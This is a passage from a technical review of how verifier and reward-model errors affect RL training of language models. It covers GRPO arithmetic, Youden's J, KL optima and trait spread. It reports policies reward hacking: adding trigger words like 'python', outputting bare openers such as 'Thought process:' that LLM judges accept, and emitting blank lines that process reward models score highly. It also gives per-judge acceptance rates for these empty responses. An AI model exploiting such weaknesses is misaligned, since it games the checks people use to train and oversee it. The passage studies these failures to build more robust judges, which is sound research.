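Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a problem and only one is correct. With accurate rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO gives the correct attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. If the scorer also gives 1 to one of the failures, the mean reward rises to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433, so the correct attempt and the over-scored failure both get +1.73, and the other six get −0.58. The update then reinforces the over-scored failure as much as the success, and it reinforces the success less than it would have with accurate rewards.

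Under-scoring can instead train the policy away from a correct method. Suppose two of the eight attempts are correct, one by a familiar method and one by a method that is new to the scorer. Accurate rewards would give each of them +1.73. If the scorer rejects the new method, the familiar one gets +2.65 and the new one gets −0.38, the same as the six failures, so training makes all seven less likely. If the new method had produced the only correct answer, rejecting it would have made every reward 0, and the group would have produced no update.

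Over many groups, the result depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the prompt or output, such as a keyword or a format. Random error rates stay constant during training, but systematic error rates can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid the errors.

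### Random errors and Youden's J

Two rates describe a verifier with random errors. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Youden's J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. If a verifier accepts 80% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.5. A correct output earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3, so the updates favour correct outputs in the long run, even though many individual updates don't.

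Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for this process. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. With large groups and small updates, it changes at the rate

$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only $J$ can be negative. If it is above zero, wrong answers become steadily rarer. At zero, the updates have no consistent direction. Below zero, as with a verifier that accepts 40% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that random noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate, as long as J is positive. For a policy that is right half the time, a verifier that misjudges 25% of both correct and wrong outputs has a J of 0.5 and halves the speed.

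They tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs while they corrupted the test results. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

The equation also implies that under-scoring and over-scoring can slow learning by different amounts at the same J, because they affect $\sigma$ differently. Compare a verifier that randomly rejects half of all correct outputs with one that randomly accepts half of all wrong ones. Both have a J of 0.5. If the policy is right 10% of the time, $\sigma$ is 0.22 with the under-scoring verifier and 0.50 with the over-scoring one, so the policy learns about 2.3 times as fast with under-scoring. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the two values of $\sigma$ swap and over-scoring is the milder error. This is because wrong outputs become rarer as the policy improves, so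 over-scoring affects fewer outputs and under-scoring affects more.

The available results partly fit this calculation. *Checking the Checkers* reports that at a J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' coding runs reached 16.0 with mostly under-scoring and 14.6 with mostly over-scoring, compared with 20.8 without noise. The policies in those runs were wrong most of the time. Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B on arithmetic, where it reached 93.5% accuracy with an accurate verifier, 87.4% when the verifier accepted half of the wrong answers at random, and 80.0% when it rejected half of the correct ones. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, did worse when the verifier accepted wrong answers (82.2%) than when it rejected correct ones (84.1%). That model also answered correctly most of the time by the end, so the calculation can't be the whole explanation.

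All of these noisy runs finished below their noise-free counterparts. The theory allows unlimited training, so these results don't contradict it, but developers stop after a fixed number of steps. With a KL penalty, even longer training may not close the gap. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Rad and colleagues' analysis implies that a penalized policy settles at a point that depends on J.

### How much noise coding runs tolerated

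In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. In the main experiment, they randomly chose some groups of programs and inverted every test result in them, so that the best programs got the lowest rewards. They then scored the trained policies on 90 validation problems, using the correct test results.

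Late in training, the policy averaged 0.890 without noise. The average was within one percentage point of that at inversion rates of 5% to 20%, 1.4 points lower at 25%, and 2.0 points lower at 30%. Performance dropped substantially at rates of 40% and above. The small differences are uncertain. At a 20% inversion rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points lower to 1.8 points higher.

Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If a share $q$ of the groups is inverted, the average advantage is $1 - 2q$ times the correct one, or 60% of it when $q$ is 20% and 40% when $q$ is 30%. The direction stays right on average until half of the groups are inverted.

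At the same rate, errors in individual outputs did more damage than errors across whole groups. Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.900 without noise, 0.891 when 10% noise inverted the rewards of whole groups, and 0.864 when it inverted those of single programs. GLM4 9B, another open model, showed a similar difference. One likely reason is that individual errors affect more groups. With eight outputs per group, independent errors at a 10% rate leave every reward correct in only 43% of groups, whereas whole-group errors leave 90% of groups intact. Most settings were run only once or twice.

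Two features of the experiment probably make the tolerance look greater than it would be in practice. Noise never affected the −0.25 penalty for programs without a properly marked code block, so even a policy with useless test results could learn the format. The researchers also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the verifier was never consistently wrong about the same problem. They separately varied the rates at which whole groups were wrongly rejected or accepted, but that experiment can't show which error is worse, because failing every program in a group and passing every program both make the rewards equal and remove the group's signal.

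Results from other studies vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of the questions inverted, compared with 75.9% without noise. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% inverted, although a J of 0.4 should only slow learning. In another study, which trained with a KL penalty but no clipping, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

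Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best validation score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct outputs they saw, but a larger share of the small judge's positive verdicts were wrong. This suggests that over-scoring caused the decline, but it isn't conclusive, because each judge had only one run and scored a different policy's outputs. When a policy gets worse, that alone lowers the share of positive verdicts that are right.

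### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues started with a perfect verifier and added mistakes by rule, so they could control the pattern of errors exactly. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four attempts at each. They chose a difficulty at which both models started at about 20% accuracy and could reach roughly 90% with the perfect verifier.

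The table gives the accuracy of single attempts on 500 fresh problems after training.

| What the verifier did wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepted 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejected 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
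| Rejected correct answers that used a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejected correct answers that didn't use that format | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted answers within 100% of the true value | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepted any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

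Egashira and colleagues sort the training curves into four outcomes. In the ideal case, the verifier makes almost no errors and accuracy rises as it would with a perfect verifier. In a delayed run, accuracy lags but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it improves but levels off lower. In a collapse, it eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero.

They class the random errors and the systematic rejections as delays. For OLMo3-7B with half of its correct answers rejected, "delay" understates the effect, because the model was still 13.5 points behind at the end. The policy could often get around systematic rejection easily. When the verifier rejected a format, the policy stopped using it and then learned the arithmetic normally.

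An extreme version rejected every correct answer written in English. Nearly all correct answers initially scored 0, so J was close to zero, but both models still learned the task after a longer delay. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, while OLMo3-7B inserted repeated English words that made the language-detection program misclassify its answers.

Systematic over-scoring led to plateaus and collapses. With the rule that accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then got a reward of 1, so rewards did not differ within groups and the policy could not learn to be exact. A rule that accepted wrong answers only when the output's length fell within a certain range was harder to exploit. Its false-positive rate usually stayed below 30%, and most of those runs were only delayed.

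The main patterns held in repeated runs with three random seeds and in shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter model. They didn't all hold for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", so that error had no effect. But it collapsed under most of the rules that accepted approximate answers, perhaps because it could already get close to the right answer and those rules didn't reward it for doing better.

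### Why "python" was worse than "Certainly"

Both trigger words guaranteed a reward, and a policy could in principle have added either one to a correct solution. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and continued with mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up result. For the problem above, one such output gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

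At the start of training, an ordinary output gets a reward only if it is correct, about 20% of the time, while an output with the trigger word always gets one. The policy therefore moves toward whatever style usually accompanies the word. Solutions that begin with "Certainly" are no worse than others, so accuracy does not fall, but it stops improving once every output contains the word. Outputs with imitation code are usually wrong, so accuracy falls as they spread.

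This collapse occurred even though J was never negative. The verifier accepted every correct answer, with or without the trigger, so its true-positive rate was always 100% and J could not fall below zero. Rad and colleagues' condition rules out a collapse only if errors are random. With systematic errors, a wrong answer in one style can receive a higher reward than the average answer in another.

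Suppose $n$ outputs contain a trigger, and a perfect verifier would give them the advantages $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Egashira and colleagues use the average of these, which they call the conditional advantage, to measure how the trigger relates to real success:

$$C = \frac{a_1 + \dots + a_n}{n}$$

In a group of eight with two correct answers, a perfect verifier gives each correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A phrase that appears in one correct and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of about +0.58. If the phrase appears only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

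They then tested about 60 three-token phrases as triggers, training OLMo3-7B once with each. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's outputs before training. Four of them illustrate the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
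| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce plateaus whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with correct solutions. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the prompt, which contains those words, instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared, plausibly because the policy learned to solve the problems before it had sampled the phrases often enough to adopt them.

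The starting error rate alone would not have predicted these results. "To the result" and "reason step by" appeared about equally often at first, but one run ended at 0.68 and the other at 0.02. In another experiment, which used approximate answers, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted wrong answers by accepting only those above the true value, or only those below it. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, yet the final results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. A one-sided range appears to teach the policy to overestimate or underestimate, because the true value is no longer in the middle.

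The effect of a trigger also depends on how reliably it earns undeserved reward. When "python" did so only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited it. When the perfect verifier was used on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step. In most of these tests, the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

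Conditional advantage is more useful for explaining a failure than for preventing one. It requires true rewards and a suspected trigger, and a developer with an ordinary learned reward may have neither. The evidence for its predictive value also comes from only one run per phrase on one simple task. But collapses have occurred with ordinary LLM judges that nobody had tampered with.

### Vision-language rewards in games and robotics

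A vision-language reward model compares images or video of an agent's behaviour with a written instruction. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied models that convert both into lists of numbers and give higher rewards for more similar lists. In Montezuma's Revenge, such a model rewarded an agent for falling off cliffs. The models also gave high scores when the researchers reversed a recording or left out half of a two-part task.

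To separate these errors from the models' other weaknesses, Huang and colleagues built simulated reward models that read the agent's position directly from the game. The agents' goal was to leave through a particular door. Some agents also received an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Rewards in addition to the game's own | Success rate | Learning score |
| --- | --- | --- |
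| None | 0% | None succeeded |
| Accurate instruction reward | 100% | 0.287 |
| Exploration bonus | 100% | 0.550 |
| Bonus and accurate instruction reward | 100% | 0.608 |
| Bonus and small rewards anywhere near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Bonus and rewards for completing instructions in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

The learning score is the area under the curve of total reward, so agents that learn sooner score higher. Agents rewarded for completing instructions in any order kept walking toward the door without the key that opens it.

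Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only an exploration bonus as a case of complete under-scoring, since it never gets a reward for following an instruction. It did better than both over-scored agents, and they conclude that over-scoring is more harmful. The difference is large, but the conclusion depends on the bonus, which gave the agent another reason to explore. Without the bonus, the agent that received no instruction rewards never succeeded, while the agent with accurate instruction rewards always did.

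They also compared partial errors, either removing a percentage of the rewards for real progress or adding small rewards across the same percentage of the map. Over-scoring again did more damage, but it also involved more errors, since a map has far more locations than targets.

They propose a stricter reward that the agent receives only once per instruction, and only when the similarity is high. They also give less weight to instructions that the model rewards too often. These changes reduce over-scoring but can increase under-scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge, they helped one agent more when it also had an exploration bonus. Its average success score rose from 0.142 to 0.162 without the bonus, and from 0.176 to 0.267 with it.

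In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) give examples of both errors on a real robot arm. They used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, to rate attempts from 1 to 5. It gave a 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it. It also gave a 5 when the arm was supposed to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. When Lee and colleagues prompted the model to describe the failed drawer attempt, its answer included a firm grasp and a successful pull, neither of which the video clearly showed.

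They trained the arm's policy on two tasks with rewards from a person, from this model and from their own RoboReward 8B. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The ranking matches the models' accuracy on a separate set of 2,831 rated attempts, where RoboReward 8B was off by 0.67 points on average and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91. But a failure scored 5 and a success scored 1 add equally to the average error. Lee and colleagues argue that over-scoring reinforces the wrong behaviour while under-scoring weakens the signal. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much each contributed to the poorer results.

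### When the correct strategy is rare

Systematic under-scoring was the milder error in most of these experiments, but the policies nearly always had another way to earn the reward. A model that couldn't use one equation format could use another, and the agent in Montezuma's Revenge had its exploration bonus. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects every answer in some domain, training there can at best plateau.

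Natural under-scoring also measurably harms training. *Checking the Checkers* describes mathematics runs in which a rule-based checker rejected some correct answers. The policy learned more slowly at first and finished at 51.8, compared with 54.5 when a small language model rechecked the rejected answers. Such errors may also be more common where correct answers are scarce. Zhou and colleagues' judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

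Suppose a policy uses an unusual correct method in one attempt out of 100. The method then appears in about 8% of groups of eight attempts. If the scorer rejects it while accepting other answers, each appearance makes the policy less likely to use it again. Once the policy uses it in only one attempt out of 10,000, it appears in fewer than one group in 1,000. A later correction to the scorer would then have almost no examples of the method to reward. An over-scored failure, by contrast, becomes more common, which gives developers more chances to notice it.

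The worst case for a rare method is a group with both kinds of error. If the method produces the only correct answer among eight, and the scorer rejects that answer but accepts one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the correct one gets −0.38. If the scorer had rejected all eight, the group would have had no effect.

Rad and colleagues' theory suggests that a rare method is at risk even with a perfect verifier. If $y_i$ is method $i$'s share of all the correct answers, its share grows only if

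$$y_i > \sum_j y_j^2$$

With two correct methods at 90% and 10%, the right-hand side is 0.82, so the common method becomes more likely and the rare one less likely, although both always get a reward of 1. Eventually the method that was most common at the start takes over. Under-scoring would make the rare method disappear faster, and so would deliberate pessimism toward unfamiliar outputs. But the theory treats each method as a separate option, whereas a language model can strengthen a rare method by learning related skills on other problems.

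Egashira and colleagues' language experiment gives some reason for optimism. Correct answers that avoided the English filter were very rare at first, but the policies found them because nothing else earned a reward. No experiment here tested the opposite case, in which a scorer rejects a rare correct method while a common one keeps earning rewards. The danger that the policy will never sample the rare method again is therefore inferred from the update rule and the theory.

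Such a loss would also be hard to detect from error rates. In the language experiment, the verifier rejected close to 100% of correct answers at first. This share fell quickly, although the rule never changed, because the policy stopped producing most of the answers that the rule rejected.

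## How a rare over-scored output comes to dominate

A KL penalty discourages departures from the reference policy, but an output that the reference policy almost never produces can still become the trained policy's usual response. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability, so a moderately large scoring error can outweigh it even when the change is enormous.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

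Take a single prompt and suppose that the policy can give each output $y$ any probability. Training then maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

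where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest at $\pi = \pi^*$. At this optimum, each output's probability is therefore its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, normalized.

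Suppose every ordinary response to a prompt should score 0 and does. One odd response, with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, should also score 0 but scores 5, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, the odd response has a weight of about 2.2, while all the others together have a weight of 0.9999. The odd response therefore ends up with 2.2/3.2, or 69%, of the probability. The KL divergence is then about 5.7, so the penalty is 2.9 points, which is less than the 3.4-point rise in the average score.

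The result depends strongly on $\beta$. The same response would end with 1.5% of the probability if $\beta$ were 1, and with more than 99.99% if it were 0.25. Rarity offers much less protection than a high $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a response that starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs a score advantage of 4.6 to take half the probability, and one that starts at 1 in 100 million needs only 9.2.

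In this example the policy loses variety but no true reward, because the odd response has the same true reward as the others. If its true reward were −2 and its score were 3, also an error of 5, it would end with only 3.9% of the probability. With an error of 7 instead, it would end with 69%, and the average true reward would fall by 1.4. Under-scoring such a rare response has almost no effect on the average, since the response can lose only its initial probability of one in ten thousand.

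Recent runs often use values of $\beta$ far smaller than 0.5. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, the largest possible factor is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. A response with a reference probability of one in ten billion could then end up with a probability of 88%. This is only a rough guide to GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the effective size of the rewards. But it suggests that a penalty this weak has little influence on where the policy ends up, although it may slow the policy down on the way.

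### Why the takeover can be sudden

The formula describes the result of unlimited training. A finite run must sample the odd response before it can reinforce it, because GRPO updates the policy only on outputs that the policy has produced. If the response is a style that fits any prompt, and the policy uses it once in 10,000 attempts, a run with 25,600 samples has a 92% chance of producing it at least once. If the policy uses it once in a million attempts, the chance is 2.5%.

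Suppose the style starts at 1 in 10,000 outputs, each training step uses 256 samples, and each step in which the style appears raises its probability by 20%. At first the style appears about once in 39 steps. It takes roughly 240 steps to grow to 1 in 260, but only about 30 more to reach half of all outputs. Someone who read a few dozen outputs at step 200 would probably see nothing wrong. The growth rates in a real run will differ, but growth will still start slowly and then speed up, because a style can grow only when the policy samples it.

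A policy may also reach a rare output through intermediate ones. If slightly shorter responses keep scoring slightly higher, the policy can approach an almost empty response without the initial policy having to produce one by chance.

### Responses that stop after the opening phrase

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a run in which a policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence surged. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model. It read the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and gave a reward of 1 if the response matched the reference and 0 otherwise. By the end, the policy was writing only the opening of a solution, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge consistently accepted it.

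Responses that announce a step-by-step approach and then stop are rare, but many ordinary solutions begin with the same kind of announcement. The policy can produce these empty responses just by raising the probability of stopping after the announcement, which is a much smaller change than learning to write an unfamiliar kind of text.

Zhao and colleagues then tested 12 judges on ten responses that contain no answer. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the others were opening phrases, including the word "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each response as the answer to about 18,000 questions from five test sets, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table also gives the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary answers with human labels.

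| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one test set | VerifyBench accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
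| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Master-RM-32B (retrained) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.2% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict these errors. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 4 Sonnet differed by less than one point on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than five times as many empty responses. A low error rate on one test set also did not guarantee a low rate on another. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank space on a multi-subject question set, but it accepted one on 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

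These rates help explain the collapse. On MATH, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" 87.8% of the time, even though the prompt for the general-purpose judges instructed them to reject unclear or incomplete solutions. Any policy whose real solutions are accepted less often than that can raise its average reward by outputting that phrase instead.

The judges may have been trying to answer the question instead of evaluating the response. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions, where a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers agree.

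Having the judge reason before each verdict did not reliably reduce how often it accepted empty responses. With this reasoning and a majority vote of five, Qwen2.5-72B's overall acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but its rate on GSM8K rose to 95.5%. The same change raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. Larger judges were not necessarily safer either. Among Qwen2.5 models, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions combined low acceptance rates with good agreement with GPT-4o, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions accepted more empty responses.

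To build a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues started from an existing dataset of 160,000 judged responses. They sampled 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. A typical one is a statement that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average. They labelled all 20,000 fragments as wrong, added them to the original data and trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data. None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data.

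The fairest comparison is between Master-RM-7B and Multi-sub RM, which share a starting model and the original 160,000 examples. Adding the fragments to Master-RM-7B's training reduced the average acceptance rate from 1.1% to 0.1% and the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a judge. The fragments mattered more for the worst cases, which are the ones a policy would find. They didn't make the judge too strict, since its agreement with people was almost unchanged (0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM, where 1 is perfect agreement).

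A policy could find weaknesses that a fixed list of ten responses misses. Zhao and colleagues searched automatically for phrases similar to those on their list and found that GPT-4o accepted "mental process" on 16.1% of GSM8K problems. They suggest that phrases from the end of a solution, such as those announcing a check of the work, could have the same effect.

### Process rewards and very short solutions

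Rewarding each step of a solution gives the policy more detailed feedback, but it can also favor short responses. Suppose each step of an honest solution has a 95% chance of looking correct to the reward model. Ten steps all look correct only 60% of the time, while a single step does so 95% of the time. If the reward depends on the worst step, the policy scores higher on average by stopping early.

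*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compares two process reward models used to train a policy. Both started from the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and learned from the same mathematical solutions. The supervised one learned from labels that mark the first wrong step in each solution. The unsupervised one learned without labels to locate errors where the language model's probabilities for the marks "correct" and "incorrect" made them most plausible, judged over several solutions at once. The policy's reward was roughly the lowest score of any step.

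With the supervised reward model, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed around iteration 30. Its responses became empty or nonsensical, sometimes just blank lines, yet the reward model scored them highly. With the unsupervised reward model, the policy collapsed differently, around iteration 100. Asked for the sum of the solutions to $|2n - 7| = 3$, it correctly explained that the absolute value leads to two equations, then stopped.

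Blank lines are a clear case of over-scoring. The single correct step is more like the abstract in *ACTG-ARL* that satisfied every rubric item, because the step deserved its mark but the reward didn't depend on finishing the problem. Judging steps more accurately would not fix this, because the reward also has to depend on whether the response reaches an answer.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues introduced the lowest-step reward in *Stop Summation* (2025). They argued that a policy will inevitably exploit process rewards if it has no other reward. To prevent this, they proposed also checking the final answer on some of the problems. When Gadetsky and colleagues added this check on 10% of the problems, at least one Qwen2.5-7B run with each reward model still collapsed before the end.

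They also found exceptions to the claim that exploitation is inevitable. Two policies that started from mathematics models completed all 532 iterations on the unsupervised reward alone without signs of exploitation. The smaller one finished about 4 points ahead of a policy trained on answer checks. With the supervised reward, the larger policy collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations and the smaller one after several hundred. These runs don't rule out a later collapse with the unsupervised reward.

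A test on ordinary solutions would not have revealed the difference. When each reward model chose the best of eight solutions to a problem, the supervised model's choice was correct 60.0% of the time and the unsupervised model's 60.1%. The solutions were real attempts from an unchanged policy, so neither reward model scored blank lines.

### How a trait spreads with the reward

A trait of a model's outputs, such as a favourite word, can spread even if no designer meant to reward it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is mainly meant to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address them.

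Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, separately derive an equation for the spread of a trait. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if an output has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of $s$ is the share of outputs with the trait. Let $\omega(y)$ be an output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The new share is the old average of $\omega s$, and the old average of $\omega$ is 1, so the change in the share is

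$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. If 1% of responses mention a goblin, and an update makes those responses 10% more likely on average, the share rises to 1.1%. The mention only has to appear more often in the responses that training reinforces, even if it doesn't cause their higher reward. If no response has the trait, $s$ is always 0, so the covariance is 0 and the trait can't spread by this route.

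For a small update that changes each output's probability in proportion to its advantage, the covariance implies that the trait's relative growth equals the step size times the average advantage of the outputs that have it. Suppose the reward model over-scores those outputs by $e$, and they would otherwise score the same on average as the rest. If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation and the outputs' current share is $T$, their average advantage is $e(1 - T)$. While the trait is rare, its relative growth is therefore close to the step size times $e$. Relative growth slows as the trait spreads, because the average score rises.

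Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the policy's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the policy ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation closely matched the growth of this behavior over 100 updates.

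The close match is less impressive than it sounds because the equation is true by definition. Calculating $\omega$ also requires the policy from after the update, so the equation can attribute a change that has already happened but can't forecast the next one. Nor does the experiment cleanly isolate an incidental trait, since deference was a useful strategy for a model that was weak at arithmetic. With four options, following a suggestion that is right half the time earns twice as much reward as guessing.

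OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed an incidental habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew with later models, and OpenAI traced it to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

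To find the cause, OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. Comparing outputs for the same task matters because some tasks could invite both playful metaphors and high rewards. The figure counts datasets, so it doesn't measure how much extra reward the words earned.

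Training applied the Nerdy reward only to prompts with the Nerdy instructions, but the mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion on prompts without them. The optimum derived above doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately and leaves the policy unchanged wherever all outputs score the same. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one kind of prompt can change its responses to others.

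OpenAI describes a second route, in which developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for later training. The company found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5. Repeated use of such examples can entrench a habit even after the original reward is gone. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

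This account gives stronger evidence for where the habit began than for how it spread, because the company doesn't report a training run that differed only in the Nerdy reward. The case is also mild, since the word "goblin" is easy to search for once somebody has noticed the habit, whereas agreeing too readily with users has no single telltale word.

### The overoptimization curve

The collapsed runs are extreme examples of overoptimization. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the smaller ones trained on its labels had 3 million to 3 billion. As training against the smaller models continued, the gold reward rose and then fell, approximately according to

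$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

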